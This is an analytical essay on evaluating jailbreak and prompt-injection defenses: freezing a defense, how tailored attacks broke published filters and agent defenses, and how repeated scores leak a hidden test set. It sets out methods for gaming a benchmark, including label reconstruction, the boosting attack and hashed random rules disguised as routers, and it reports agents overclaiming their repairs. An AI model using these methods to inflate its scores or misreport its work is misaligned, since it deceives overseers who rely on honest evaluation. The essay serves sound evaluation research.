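The builder first hands over everything that affects the filter's decisions, including the weights, the code, any system prompt and the threshold (the score above which the filter blocks a prompt). A builder who could adjust the threshold after seeing the attacks would choose the value that made the filter look best. A filter that calls a model on another company's server needs a fixed version of that model, because providers can change their models without notice.

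The package should also include the random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices, so the evaluator can repeat the run exactly. Attackers should know how the defense uses randomness but not the seeds. Athalye and colleagues followed this rule. One of the defenses they broke resized and padded each image at random. Its builders had tested it only with attacks that assumed a few fixed patterns or ignored the randomness. Athalye and colleagues designed their attack to work across the whole range of patterns.

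The evaluator then publishes a cryptographic hash of the package, which lets anyone check later that the attackers faced the version the builder handed in. The hash does not show that the attacks were written afterwards, so the evaluator also needs a dated log of them.

Next, the evaluator decides what to tell the attackers. Athalye and colleagues think the evaluator should at least disclose the model's architecture and training algorithm and let attackers query the defense. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) follows the standard security assumption that the attacker knows the defense's design. The more the attackers know, the harder the test, so the evaluator should report what they knew along with the score.

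The budget covers the number of attempts, the computing power and the time. The stopping rule determines when a contest ends, which in Jain and colleagues' benchmark is at the first success or after 15 attempts. Without such a rule, attackers could continue until they succeed, or the evaluator could stop while the defense is ahead. The number of attempts can matter more than their quality. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues calculate in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that an attack with a 1% chance of success on each independent try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

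The evaluator should also define success before the first attack, because the definition can greatly change the score. In the 2015 antivirus test, Emsisoft's product blocked 777 of the 1,463 files by itself and left the decision to the user for another 667. The testers gave half credit for those 667, so the product scored 76%. It would have scored 53% with no credit for them and 99% with full credit.

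Where possible, a program should check whether an attack succeeded. Shi and colleagues count an attack as successful only if Gemini calls the function that sends out the user's private data. Graders based on language models are less reliable. *ACEA* (2026), which presents a platform for contests between attackers and defenders, warns that such a grader cannot tell a real data leak from a plausible made-up one. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems and the grader is 80% accurate on both. The measured success rates are 46% and 60%, because the grader makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems.

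The attackers can explore as much as their budget allows, but only one round should count, and it should use material they have not practiced on. In the SaTML contest, that material was a new secret. Because attacks can overfit, Shi and colleagues developed theirs on one set of invented conversations and scored them on 500 others. Afterwards, the evaluator publishes the rules, the score and all attempts, including the failures. Others can then check the result, but the published attacks are unsuitable for judging any later defense.

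### Revising the defense after the results

Suppose 40 attacks get past the frozen filter, and the builder trains a new version that blocks all 40. Those attacks are now development data because the builder used them to make the new version, so a perfect score on them would be weak evidence that the filter blocks new attacks. Athalye and colleagues draw the same conclusion for tailored attacks. After any change to a defense, an adaptive attack must take the new version into account.

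Old attacks can make a new model look more robust than it is, as Google found with Gemini. Shi and colleagues had 1,799 prompts containing attacks optimized against Gemini 2.0, which succeeded 92% of the time. After Google trained Gemini 2.5 on automatically generated attacks, the old prompts succeeded only 18% of the time. The new model had not simply memorized them, since they involved tools that the training had left out. Yet in some scenarios, new attacks aimed at Gemini 2.5 worked much more often than the old ones, and the researchers write that they would have overestimated the model's robustness without these new attacks.

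Old attacks remain useful for training and for checking that an update has not reintroduced a known vulnerability. But a revised defense has no post-freeze score until someone freezes it and attacks it again.

### Scores that depend on the attacker

A score from attacks written after the freeze depends on the attackers' skill and effort as well as the strength of the defense. Jain and colleagues also held a competition in spring 2026 in which teams submitted attackers and defenders built on the same open model. The choice of attacker affected the attack success rate almost as much as the choice of defender, with a gap of 23.3 percentage points between the best and worst attackers and 26.5 points between the best and worst defenders.

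Two defenses that faced different attackers are hard to compare. Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each of 12 published defenses, and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. They warn that their results are not necessarily comparable across defenses. Comparison can be hard even when the attackers are the same, because they improve with practice. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) notes that OpenAI's o3 joined a month-long attack competition late, which may have inflated the success rate against it.

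Some comparisons go wrong because the attackers had different numbers of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a claim that one jailbreak method, with a success rate of 89%, was better than another with 31%. The first method had 392 tries per request and the second had one. They also put harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model up to 50 times each without a jailbreak, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on that model, though with a different grader.

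A fixed budget makes comparisons fairer because every defense faces the same attackers with the same information, number of attempts and grader. But Athalye and colleagues object to artificial limits on computing power. They argue that a defense that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. Nasr and colleagues make a similar argument about defenses that a cluster of GPUs could break in a day.

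Evaluators can meet this objection by reporting success rates at several budgets. In Jain and colleagues' main experiment, the success rates against three leading models rose from 0–1% after one attempt to 7.9–16.8% after 15. The rates were still rising when the attackers ran out of attempts, so the figures for 15 attempts support a comparison at that budget but provide little evidence about an attacker who makes more attempts. Evaluators can also report the cost of a successful attack. Shi and colleagues could create a highly effective attack on the undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash for less than $10.

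Evaluators can also run every attacker against every defense, which helps distinguish strong defenses from those that faced only weak attackers. *ACEA* supports this by letting one team's attacker face another team's defender on the same target model. Running a shared set of blind attacks alongside the tailored ones gives another common basis for comparing defenses.

### What a failed attack proves

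One successful attack proves that a defense can be broken, but a failed attack may only mean that the attacker was weak. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows how to calculate how strongly a failed attack supports the defense. The result depends on how often the same attack campaign would succeed against a weak defense and against a sound one.

For example, suppose a defense is equally likely to be weak or sound. If the campaign would break 90% of weak defenses and 10% of sound ones, its failure lowers the probability that this defense is weak from 50% to 10%. If it would break 90% of weak defenses but also 85% of sound ones, the probability falls only to 40%. If less skilled attackers would break 20% of weak defenses and 5% of sound ones, their failure lowers the probability only to about 46%.

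Evaluators can estimate the first rate with a positive control, a defense they know to be weak. If the attackers cannot break it, their failure against the new defense is little evidence that the new defense is sound. The rate for sound defenses is harder to estimate, as Kaur acknowledges, because evaluators would need a defense they know to be sound.

Kaur also warns against counting every attempt as separate evidence. A hundred attempts that each build on the last count as one trial. For a second trial, a different attacker must start over without having seen the first one's work. With the 90% and 10% rates, two independent failed trials would reduce the probability that the defense is weak to about 1%.

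### The cost of each round

Human attackers are expensive and vary in skill. Nasr and colleagues recruited more than 500 participants for their online competition. The antivirus tests also took a lot of work, even though the testers did not have to write the malware. AV-Comparatives released its results months after the freeze and ran the test only if enough vendors signed up. It lists two *Heuristic / Behavioural Tests* a year from 2009 to 2011 and one a year from 2012 to 2015.

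AI attackers make frequent rounds more practical. Shi and colleagues turned to automated attacks after finding that manual testing could not keep up with Gemini's development. Different AI attackers also find different weaknesses. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, three attacker models together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone, though with three times as many contests. But AI attackers refuse to write some kinds of attack, so the researchers recommend human testing too.

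Even with AI attackers, fully testing every version with attacks written after it is frozen would take a lot of work. Jain and colleagues ran 315 contests against each model, with up to 15 attempts per contest. The agents in Anthropic's follow-up experiments on jailbreaks produced 453 methods, so testing each one as thoroughly would take about 143,000 contests. An evaluator is more likely to write new attacks only for the final version and guide the agent until then with scores from an existing suite.

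## How defenses fared against attacks tailored to them

A defense can fail against a tailored attack even after its builders have tried tailored attacks of their own. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen classifier defenses from leading machine learning conferences and broke all of them. Almost no builders tested their defenses against tailored attacks in 2017. About a third did in 2018, the year of Athalye and colleagues' study, and nearly all did by 2020. But their attacks were often too weak. Many builders took an attack that had broken an earlier defense and did not adapt it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues, with full access to each model and using only existing techniques, reduced the accuracy of most of the defended models to that of a model with no defense.

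### Twelve defenses for language models

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues ran a similar test on defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The builders of most of the 12 defenses had reported attack success rates near zero. Three of the defenses add instructions to the prompt, three train the model on examples of attacks, four are filters, and two rely on a secret that attackers supposedly do not know.

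The attackers differed in what they knew and how many attempts they could make. One automated attacker could query its target up to 800 times per scenario and saw the confidence score of any filter it faced. Another received the methods section of the paper describing the defense and made 32 runs of five attempts on each test item. The people in the online contest did not know that some of their targets had defenses.

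MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools such as email and calendars. The tailored attack raised the rate to 96%. On HarmBench, the attackers succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers, a training method meant to stop jailbreaks. PIGuard, the most resistant of the filters, failed 71% of the time.

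AgentDojo comes with a fixed attack, so the two kinds of test can be compared on the same benchmark. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Defense | Success of the fixed attack | Success of the tailored attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
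| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |

The tailored attack was also far more successful against the model with no defense. A rise in the other rows is therefore not enough to show that a defense worked only against the fixed attack. A fairer measure compares each rate with the rate for the undefended model:

share stopped = 1 − (attack success with the defense / attack success without it)

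Spotlighting, which uses markers to separate untrusted text from instructions, stopped 7% of the fixed attacks and 1% of the tailored ones, so the fixed test was enough to show that it gave this model almost no protection. The fixed test was seriously misleading for PIGuard and MELON. PIGuard stopped all of the fixed attacks but only 29% of the tailored ones. MELON, which re-runs the agent with a different request and looks for repeated actions, also stopped all of the fixed attacks but only 11% of the tailored ones.

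A defense can also get a good score because the model it protects is hard to attack. The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defense, so all seven defenses got perfect scores there. The tailored attack succeeded 75% of the time against the undefended model and 47% to 81% of the time against the defended versions.

Nasr and colleagues left out defenses such as CaMeL, which plans the agent's actions before the agent reads any untrusted text. In most of their scenarios, attacks on such a defense would have been certain to fail. The high failure rates they found for defenses therefore apply only to those that rely on prompts, training, filters or secrets.

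### Ten prompt-injection defenses on five models

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defenses, including CaMeL. Its attacker knew less than most of Nasr and colleagues' attackers. It knew in general what kinds of defense were in use, but not which one it faced, if any, and it saw only how often each attempt had worked. It had six rounds to improve on existing attacks.

The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini on 389 AgentDojo cases. The shares stopped are calculated from the published success rates.

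| Defense | Success of the fixed attack | Success of the tailored attack | Share stopped, fixed | Share stopped, tailored | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | – | – | 66.7% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% | 100% | 47% | 43.9% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 78% | 36% | 64.9% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% | 88% | 71% | 47.4% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% | 96% | 88% | 49.1% |
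| Progent | 8.2% | 7.7% | 86% | 85% | 63.2% |
| ROPE | 6.4% | 4.4% | 89% | 92% | 59.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% | 100% | 26.3% |

The other three defenses stopped no more than a third of either attack.

Against the undefended model, the tailored attack did slightly worse than the fixed one, partly because Ma and colleagues counted only newly written attacks, so their attacker could not reuse the fixed one. The jump from 0% to 28% against PIGuard therefore can't be explained by the tailored attack being stronger in general. PIGuard detected something in the fixed attack that the new ones lacked.

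PIGuard stopped 87% of the tailored attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash but only 36% on DeepSeek-v4-Flash, although it had stopped every fixed attack on both. On Claude Haiku 4.5, neither attack succeeded more than 2% of the time even without a defense, so the results there provide little evidence about any of the ten defenses.

The last four defenses in the table restrict what the agent may do, and they kept most or all of their protection. PIGuard, DataFilter and ProtectAI try to recognize malicious text, which an attacker can reword. But restricting actions can also stop the agent from completing ordinary tasks. With CaMeL, it completed 26.3% of them, down from 66.7%. Progent lowered the completion rate only slightly on AgentDojo, but on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, it cut the rate from 46.7% to 6.7%. ROPE did well on both benchmarks. Four of the six researchers behind AutoDojo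 also helped build ROPE, so an attack by another team would be a useful check. Two of those four also worked on PIGuard and DRIFT, which did worse.

The overall success rate also depends on the mix of tasks. Tailored attacks got past PIGuard 17.3% of the time when the user's request fully specified the action, and 54.2% of the time when the user left the choice of action to a document or message that the agent would read. The 54.2% figure comes from only 24 cases, but a suite with few tasks of that kind could make a filter look safer than it is.

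### Defenses that AI systems evolved

People designed the defenses described so far. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, August 2026) introduced HARD, in which language models analyze an agent's failures and rewrite its defense. They can change the security instructions in the agent's prompt and the rules that block certain actions. The models used fixed attacks to develop the defense. Ruan and colleagues then tested it on other fixed attacks from the same benchmark and on two kinds of tailored attack that responded to what the defended agent did.

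When the harmful request came directly from the user, HARD lowered the success rate of fixed attacks from 66.3% to 12.1%, a relative reduction of 82%. These figures come from the paper's main table, but its text gives 15.4% instead of 12.1%. Against tailored attacks that refined a single request, HARD lowered the success rate by only 27%, from 36.1% to 26.5%. The best of the three handcrafted defenses lowered it to 30.1%. That 3.6-point gap is small, given that the standard deviation across repeated runs of the fixed attacks was as high as 5.7 points. HARD did better against attacks spread over several requests, lowering their success rate by 61%, from 30.9% to 12.1%.

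The tailored attacks also reversed the ranking of two versions of HARD. Fixed attacks succeeded 12.1% of the time against the full version and 16.9% against a version that evolved only the security instructions. Tailored attacks spread over several requests succeeded 12.1% of the time against the full version and 4.8% against the simpler one. Ruan and colleagues suspect that the blocking rules caught surface patterns, so the instructions evolved under less pressure to capture general principles. An evaluator with only the fixed attacks would have chosen the version that was weaker against this kind of tailored attack.

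The results also depended on which model rewrote the defense. In a test with harmful entries planted in the agent's memory, GPT-5.5's defense lowered attack success from 63.9% to 20.3%, but the agent completed only 7.2% of users' tasks while under attack, down from 57.8% without the defense. Claude Opus 4.6's defense lowered attack success to 7.7% and raised task completion to 85.3%.

*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, September 2026) evaluates a defense that keeps changing during the test. After each successful attack, a language model writes a security policy meant to prevent similar attacks, and the agent consults the relevant policies on later tasks. The memory of policies starts empty, so the same attacks are used to develop the defense and to score it.

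Le and colleagues tested a self-evolving defense against two automated attackers, each of which had a fixed number of queries and could see only the agent's responses. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the defense cut one attacker's success rate from 98% to 17.8% and the other's from 50% to 7.8%. Llama Guard 3, a filter that did not change during the test, left the rates at 97.9% and 39.9%. The self-evolving defense helped less on the two other models, where it stopped between 46% and 77% of the attacks.

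In a separate run of 100 harmful requests, the attacker that had been more successful broke the undefended model on 98, after a median of three rounds. Against the self-evolving defense, it succeeded on 10, after a median of 11.5 rounds. The earliest successes came while the defense's memory was still empty, because the defense needed some successful attacks to learn from.

Le and colleagues tested how much protection would remain without further learning by stopping all updates to their defense after the first 100 harmful requests in a run on GLM-5.2, while the attacker continued. Over the whole run, the attacker succeeded 23.4% of the time against the undefended model, 13.4% against the frozen defense and 9.4% against a defense that kept learning. The frozen defense achieved about 70% of the reduction that the learning one did. These rates are cumulative, so they do not isolate what happened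 after the freeze. The attack method also stayed the same throughout, so the result suggests that the policies carry over to new requests from a familiar attacker but does not test them on an unfamiliar kind of attack. Le and colleagues acknowledge that their defense may be less effective against attacks that differ substantially from earlier ones.

### A defense with no successful tailored attacks

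*APEX* (October 2026) reports the most favorable result. Before the agent reads any untrusted text, APEX turns the user's request into a contract that lists the permitted actions and the permitted sources for details such as a recipient or an account number. It then checks every action against the contract. The attack success rate was 0% on five of six benchmarks and 0.56% on the sixth. The rate was also 0% under tailored attacks on all three kinds of component the agent used: tools, remote servers and packaged skills.

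One reason to take this result seriously is that APEX, like CaMeL and ROPE, can stop an attack without recognizing it, so rewording the attack is less likely to help. The paper also gives a formal argument that APEX rejects every unauthorized action if the contract captures what the user wanted, the records of tool calls are accurate, and the language model picks the right value when several fit the contract.

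Even if those assumptions hold, the claim covers only actions that pass through components registered with APEX, and it excludes harm that the user's own request allows. For example, if a user asks the agent to answer an email using the earlier messages in the thread, an attacker who wrote one of those messages may be able to influence the reply without breaking the contract.

How much weight the 0% under tailored attacks deserves depends on who wrote the attacks and how hard they tried. APEX's builders ran these attacks in their own evaluation. Most of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke had also passed tailored attacks by their own builders. Builders know their system best, but they may have the same blind spots when attacking it as when designing it, and they have less reason to keep trying after an attack fails. The evidence would be stronger if the attacks came from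 an outside team paid for each success, or if the same attackers also succeeded against a positive control.

### Software repairs under further attack

Freezing a defense and then attacking it closely resembles patching software. A programmer fixes a flaw, confirms that the original exploit no longer works, and then waits to see whether attackers find another way in. The original exploit corresponds to the attack suite, and later exploits correspond to post-freeze attacks.

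Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, studied AI agents as attackers and defenders in October 2026. They used five software environments whose flaws had no published fixes. Programs rather than language models decided whether an exploit or repair had worked.

The researchers looked at 524 intervals in which the original exploit had stopped working and the software did not change between tests. In 92 of them (18%), at least one other exploit succeeded. A test with only the original exploit would have passed all 524. The true share of vulnerable versions could be higher, because the researchers could count only the exploits they tried. But some intervals captured unfinished work that the agent might have improved before submitting. Many intervals also came from the same sessions, so the 524 are not independent trials.

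In a separate analysis of 117 rounds, the defending agent changed the code first, and the attacking agent could then read the changes. The attacker won 115 rounds. That figure overstates how often attackers got around a working repair, because the attacker also won if the repaired program failed to build or lost some of its functions. Heldt and colleagues reviewed the repair in detail for only five rounds. In one, a test confirmed that the original exploit no longer worked, but the attacker read the changes and then broke the repaired program.

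Testing a repair against only the original exploit can miss failures. In one pair, both repairs stopped that exploit, but only one also passed the additional security tests while keeping the program working, so it scored one and the other scored zero. The agents' own checks were also unreliable. In 9 of the 12 cases where an agent claimed to have completely repaired an unpublished flaw, the repair received less than full credit.

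### Three possible causes of a drop

A defense may score worse on a tailored attack because the attack is unlike those previously used against it, the attacker is more skilled or has a larger budget, or the attacker knows how the defense works. Most of these studies changed more than one of these factors at once.

Results for undefended models help show how much a stronger attacker matters. When Nasr and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, switching from the fixed attack to the tailored one raised the success rate from 30% to 100%, even though there was no defense to study. The attackers' skill also seems to explain the failures that Tramèr and colleagues found in thirteen defenses. The builders knew how their defenses worked and had access to the same techniques, but used those techniques less well.

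Attackers can succeed without being told about the defense. Nasr and colleagues compared their contest participants with the automated attacker on 29 scenarios. The participants, who did not know about the defenses, together succeeded on all 29, while the automated attacker succeeded on 69%. But this compares the combined efforts of many people with one automated run per scenario. The best single participant who tried all 29 succeeded on 75%.

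The clearest measurement of how much an attacker gains from knowing the defense comes from tests of MELON on Llama 3.3 70B. The fixed attack succeeded 35% of the time against the undefended model and 23% against MELON. The automated attacker always succeeded against the undefended model. Against MELON, it succeeded 76% of the time without knowing about the defense and 95% with full knowledge of the paper and the code. MELON therefore stopped 34% of the fixed attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, 24% of the automated attacks made without knowledge of the defense, and 5% of those made with it. The stronger attacker caused most of the rise in the success rate, but knowledge of the defense removed most of the remaining protection.

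More information does not always help an attacker. Ma and colleagues tested the filter PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, varying the number of rounds and the attacker's information separately. The attack success rate was 26.0% after two rounds, 28.0% after six and 30.8% after twelve. When they also told the attacker why each attempt had failed and showed it PIGuard's internal scores, the six-round rate fell to 23.4%. They found that the attacker had concentrated on getting past the filter and produced text that was less effective at steering the agent. Both six-round rates come from single runs on 389 cases, so the drop could also be due to chance.

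An attacker that learns by trial and error picks up some knowledge of the defense even if nobody describes it. The rise against PIGuard could therefore come from the new wording alone or from the attacker adjusting that wording to PIGuard. Testing PIGuard with attacks developed on the undefended model would help separate the two explanations. Shi and colleagues ran this kind of test on defenses for Gemini.

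None of these studies isolates overfitting to an attack suite. PIGuard's builders trained it on known attacks, and its failures show that it detected too narrow a range of attacks. A filter can have this flaw even if its builder never used a test score to revise it. HARD comes closer to the right comparison because Ruan and colleagues kept the attacks used in development separate from those used in the test, so its 12.1% on new fixed attacks does not come from memorizing the test items. To measure overfitting, they would also have to report how the final defense did on the development attacks.

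### An experiment to isolate overfitting

The evaluator would need two sets of attacks that differ only in whether the agent received scores on them. One team could write 1,000 attacks without seeing the defense, and the evaluator could split them in half at random. During development, the agent receives its score on the same 500 attacks each time, while the other 500 stay sealed. After the defense is frozen, the evaluator runs both halves against it. The halves contain the same mix of attack families and took the same skill to write, so a gap between the two scores that is too large to be chance must come from the development process.

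Further tests could then change one thing at a time. The numbers in this table are invented to show how an evaluator would read the results.

| Attacks run on the frozen filter | Success without the filter | Success with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| The 500 attacks scored during development | 60% | 4% |
| The 500 sealed attacks | 60% | 10% |
| Attacks from new families, with the same writers and budget | 60% | 20% |
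| Attacks from new families, with ten times the budget | 80% | 40% |
| The same larger budget, with writers who study the filter | 80% | 70% |

Attack success rises from 4% in the first row to 70% in the last, but overfitting accounts for only 6 of those 66 points. Unfamiliar attack families add another 10. The larger budget adds 20, but it also helps attacks against the undefended model, so the share of attacks the defense stops falls only from 67% to 50%. Attackers' knowledge of the filter then lowers that share to about 12%. A leave-one-family-out test measures only the increase from unfamiliar families.

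The effects of budget and knowledge may also depend on each other, since an attacker with few attempts has little chance to use what it knows. A full experiment would therefore include writers who study the filter but have only the small budget.

With 500 attacks in each half and success rates like those in the first two rows, chance alone would produce a gap of more than about 3 points only one time in twenty, so a 6-point gap would stand out. To detect a smaller gap, the evaluator would need more attacks or several repetitions, each with a new random split and a newly built defense. If the agent never gains access to the attacks, any real gap between the halves must have come through the scores.

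## How repeated scores reveal a hidden test

Every score an agent receives during development depends on the hidden prompts and the evaluator's labels for them, so it carries some information about both. Information about the holdout that reaches the builder is called leakage.

### How much a score can carry

One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and an answer with V possible values carries at most log₂ V bits. Accuracy on n prompts, each scored right or wrong, has n + 1 possible values, so a score carries at most log₂(n + 1) bits. For the jailbreak filter with 1,000 hidden prompts, that is just under 10 bits. An agent that knew nothing else would need 1,000 bits to learn the correct decision (block or pass) on every prompt, so it would need at least 101 scores.

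Most scores carry less information than the limit, because the agent can partly predict them. If the agent knows that a revision changes exactly 20 decisions, the new score can take only 21 values and adds at most 4.4 bits.

The number of bits of feedback also limits how far a score can drift from the population score. The margins of error for repeated submissions came from counting every filter the agent could have submitted, and each extra bit doubles that count. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, point out that this counting argument works for any feedback with a limited number of bits. The table applies it to the running example.

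| What the evaluator returns each time | Bits, at most | Margin after 10 submissions | Margin after 100 submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 1 | 7.3 points | 19 points |
| Overall accuracy | 10 | 18 points | 59 points |
| Accuracy on benign prompts and on each of ten attack families | 66 | 45 points | no useful limit |

Separate scores for each attack family help an agent see where its filter is weak, but they raise the upper limit on how much information can leak more than sixfold. Unnecessary precision raises it too. In Gallego's experiments on GPU code, each round returned three speed measurements as 64-bit numbers, or 1,920 bits over ten rounds. To guarantee that the final score was accurate to within a tenth of its range, the test would have needed about 67,000 configurations, but only 530 if each round had returned one bit. The larger figure comes from counting every digit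 as information, although the last digits of a speed measurement are mostly noise.

Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, studied how separate scores affect the test size needed in the worst case. The test must keep the best score so far accurate over k submissions, when users can weight the criteria however they like. For a fixed number of criteria, the required size grows with log k. Once the number of criteria is a large enough multiple of log k, the required size grows with √k, so a hundred times as many submissions need a test ten times as large. With a single ranking, few submissions set a new record, and the evaluator can withhold information about the others. With many criteria, far more submissions are the best under some weighting, and each of them gets an informative answer. The required size still grows with √k if the evaluator names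 only the best submission and gives no scores.

### Picking the highest score

An agent can overstate its results by keeping the filter with the highest score. Suppose it submits 150 filters that all have a population score of 50%. On 1,000 prompts, each measured score has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points (√(0.25/1,000)). If the filters' errors are independent, the highest of the 150 scores is on average 2.65 standard deviations above the mean, so the selected filter appears about 4.2 points better than it is.

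The bias grows slowly with the number of filters, from 2.7 points for 15 filters to 5.3 points for 1,500. The size of the test matters more. With 200 prompts instead of 1,000, the top scorer among 150 filters would look 9.4 points too good. The bias is smaller for accurate filters, about 2 points if all 150 have a population score of 93%. It also shrinks if the filters tend to fail on the same prompts or if one of them is clearly better than the rest.

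The simplest correction is to choose the winner on one half of the prompts and report its score on the other half. In the example, the winner would then score 50% on average. However, the choice would be noisier, and the margin of error would rise from 4.3 points to 6.1 because only 500 prompts contribute to the reported score.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, call the bias the winner's curse and correct it with many such splits. After an automated search for good prompts or programs has finished, their method, SIREN, freezes a shortlist of candidates and takes test items that the search did not use. It splits those items randomly in half ten times. In each split, it uses one half to weight the candidates, giving higher scorers more weight, and the other half to calculate their weighted average score. SIREN reports the mean of the ten averages. It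 also randomly reweights the items 2,000 times to calculate a margin of error that includes the noise in the choice of candidates.

Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on math and law questions with 11 open models, two search methods and four search budgets. Averaged over models and budgets, the winner's own score was 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on subject and search method. SIREN's estimate was within 0.2 points of the reference value.

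But little of that gap seems to be luck. The reference value describes a system that picks a candidate at random using SIREN's weights, which were almost equal in these experiments. A candidate that scored five points higher got only about 5% more weight, so the best candidate would beat the mixture even on fresh questions. When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with the fresh-data performance of the system it was meant to describe, the average error was 0.22 points for the winner's own score and 0.24 for SIREN. The winner's curse was therefore small in this setting, and the main experiment mostly measured the difference between deploying one candidate and deploying a mixture.

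SIREN's guarantee also requires that the shortlist be independent of the items used to evaluate it. If an agent has already received 100 scores on the same 1,000 prompts, every later filter may depend on all of those prompts, and splitting them afterwards can't remove that dependence. Zhang and colleagues leave open-ended adaptive search to future work.

### Comparing two scores

An agent debugging a filter will naturally compare its scores before and after a change. The difference in score depends only on the prompts where the two versions disagree. If they disagree on d prompts and the new version gets s more of them right than the old one, the new version is right on (d + s)/2 of them. When d is 1, the difference in score reveals the correct decision on that prompt.

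For example, suppose a test has three prompts. The agent can control the filter's decision on each but does not know which are attacks.

| Submission | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | pass | pass | 1 of 3 |
| B | block | pass | pass | 2 of 3 |
| C | block | block | pass | 1 of 3 |

Submission A lets every prompt through and gets one right, so the test contains one benign prompt and two attacks. B differs from A only on prompt 1 and scores higher, so prompt 1 is an attack. C differs from B only on prompt 2 and scores lower, so prompt 2 is benign. That leaves prompt 3 as the other attack. The agent can now submit a filter with a perfect score, although nobody has told it any of the labels.

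Feldman and colleagues call this method a linear scan. It is slow because each new score reveals the correct decision for only one prompt. An agent that starts with random decisions on 1,000 prompts and checks 100 of them gains about 5 percentage points, since it would have guessed half of the 100 correctly anyway. It needs fewer scores if it changes many decisions at once, in overlapping groups. Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi showed in 1963 that a number of scores proportional to n/log n is enough to identify the labels of all n prompts.

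Ordinary debugging relies on the same kind of inference as reconstructing the labels, though few agents would set out to do that. Suppose an agent adds a rule that blocks prompts containing the word "pretend", and the score rises from 93.0% to 93.4%. The agent now knows that the rule corrected four more decisions than it spoiled. A gain that small can easily be luck, as with the worthless rule that reversed 20 decisions.

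### Combining many useless rules

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a way to reach a high score without knowing anything about the task. They call it the boosting attack, after a machine learning technique that combines many weak predictors into a strong one. A version of it for the jailbreak filter has three steps:

1. Submit k rules, each of which blocks or passes every prompt at random.
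2. Reverse every rule that scored below 50%. A rule that is right 48% of the time becomes one that is right 52% of the time.
3. Submit a final filter that decides each prompt by a majority vote of the k rules.

A random rule gets about half of the n prompts right, give or take some luck. The average distance from n/2 is √(n/2π) prompts, which is 12.6 prompts when n = 1,000. After the reversals, all of that luck points in the same direction, so the average rule is right on this share of the hidden prompts:

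1/2 + 1/√(2πn) ≈ 51.3%

Now consider the vote on a single prompt. With k = 100 rules, an average of 51.3 votes are right, and the standard deviation is √k/2 = 5 votes. The average is therefore about a quarter of a standard deviation above the 50 votes needed for a tie. In general, the distance is √(2k/πn) standard deviations. By the normal approximation, the majority is right with probability

Φ(√(2k/πn)) ≈ 1/2 + (1/π) · √(k/n)

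where Φ(x) is the chance that a normally distributed quantity is less than x standard deviations above its mean. For 100 rules and 1,000 prompts, this gives about 60%. The inflation is of order √(k/n) because the average lead in the vote grows in proportion to k while the noise grows only with √k.

The final filter is still right 50% of the time on fresh prompts. The scores revealed which rules happened to suit the 1,000 hidden prompts, but those rules don't help classify any other prompt.

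Combining the rules produces a much higher score than picking the best one, using the same feedback. The best of 100 random rules would score about 54%. Blum and Hardt's original version, which discards the losing rules instead of reversing them, would reach about 57%. Feldman and colleagues give more weight to rules whose scores are further from 50%, which raises the result to about 62%. Quadrupling the number of submissions roughly doubles the inflation, so the simple majority vote would reach about 69% with 400 rules.

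### Submitting a model instead of predictions

In many machine learning competitions, entrants receive the test inputs and submit a list of predictions, so they can submit random answers. A defense-building agent may have to submit a model instead, as the agents in Anthropic's study did. It then never sees the test prompts and cannot tell the evaluator to block a specific one.

It can still submit random rules. A filter can hash each prompt, which turns the text into a random-looking number, and block the prompt if the number is odd. The same prompt always gets the same decision, and adding a different secret word before hashing creates a new rule. The final filter contains all 100 secret words, recomputes the 100 decisions for each prompt and takes the majority. Feldman and colleagues note that attacks like this, which handle each item separately, don't need access to the test items. Their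 method for reconstructing labels exactly does need them, so hiding the prompts still makes exact reconstruction harder.

Using many different prompts does not prevent the attack either. Gallego ran a simulation with 25,600 equally likely test values. Programs that sorted the values into groups, for example by hashing, inflated their scores nearly 50 times as much as programs that could only name individual values.

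A reviewer who reads the code would probably reject a filter that hashes prompts and takes a vote. Allouah and Duchi show that random rules can also be part of a working system. They simulated routers that use a random rule to send each prompt to one of two good language models. Every router performs about as well as the two models do on average, and routing between models is normal for a product. After thousands of routers had received feedback, a final router followed the majority vote of the selected rules.

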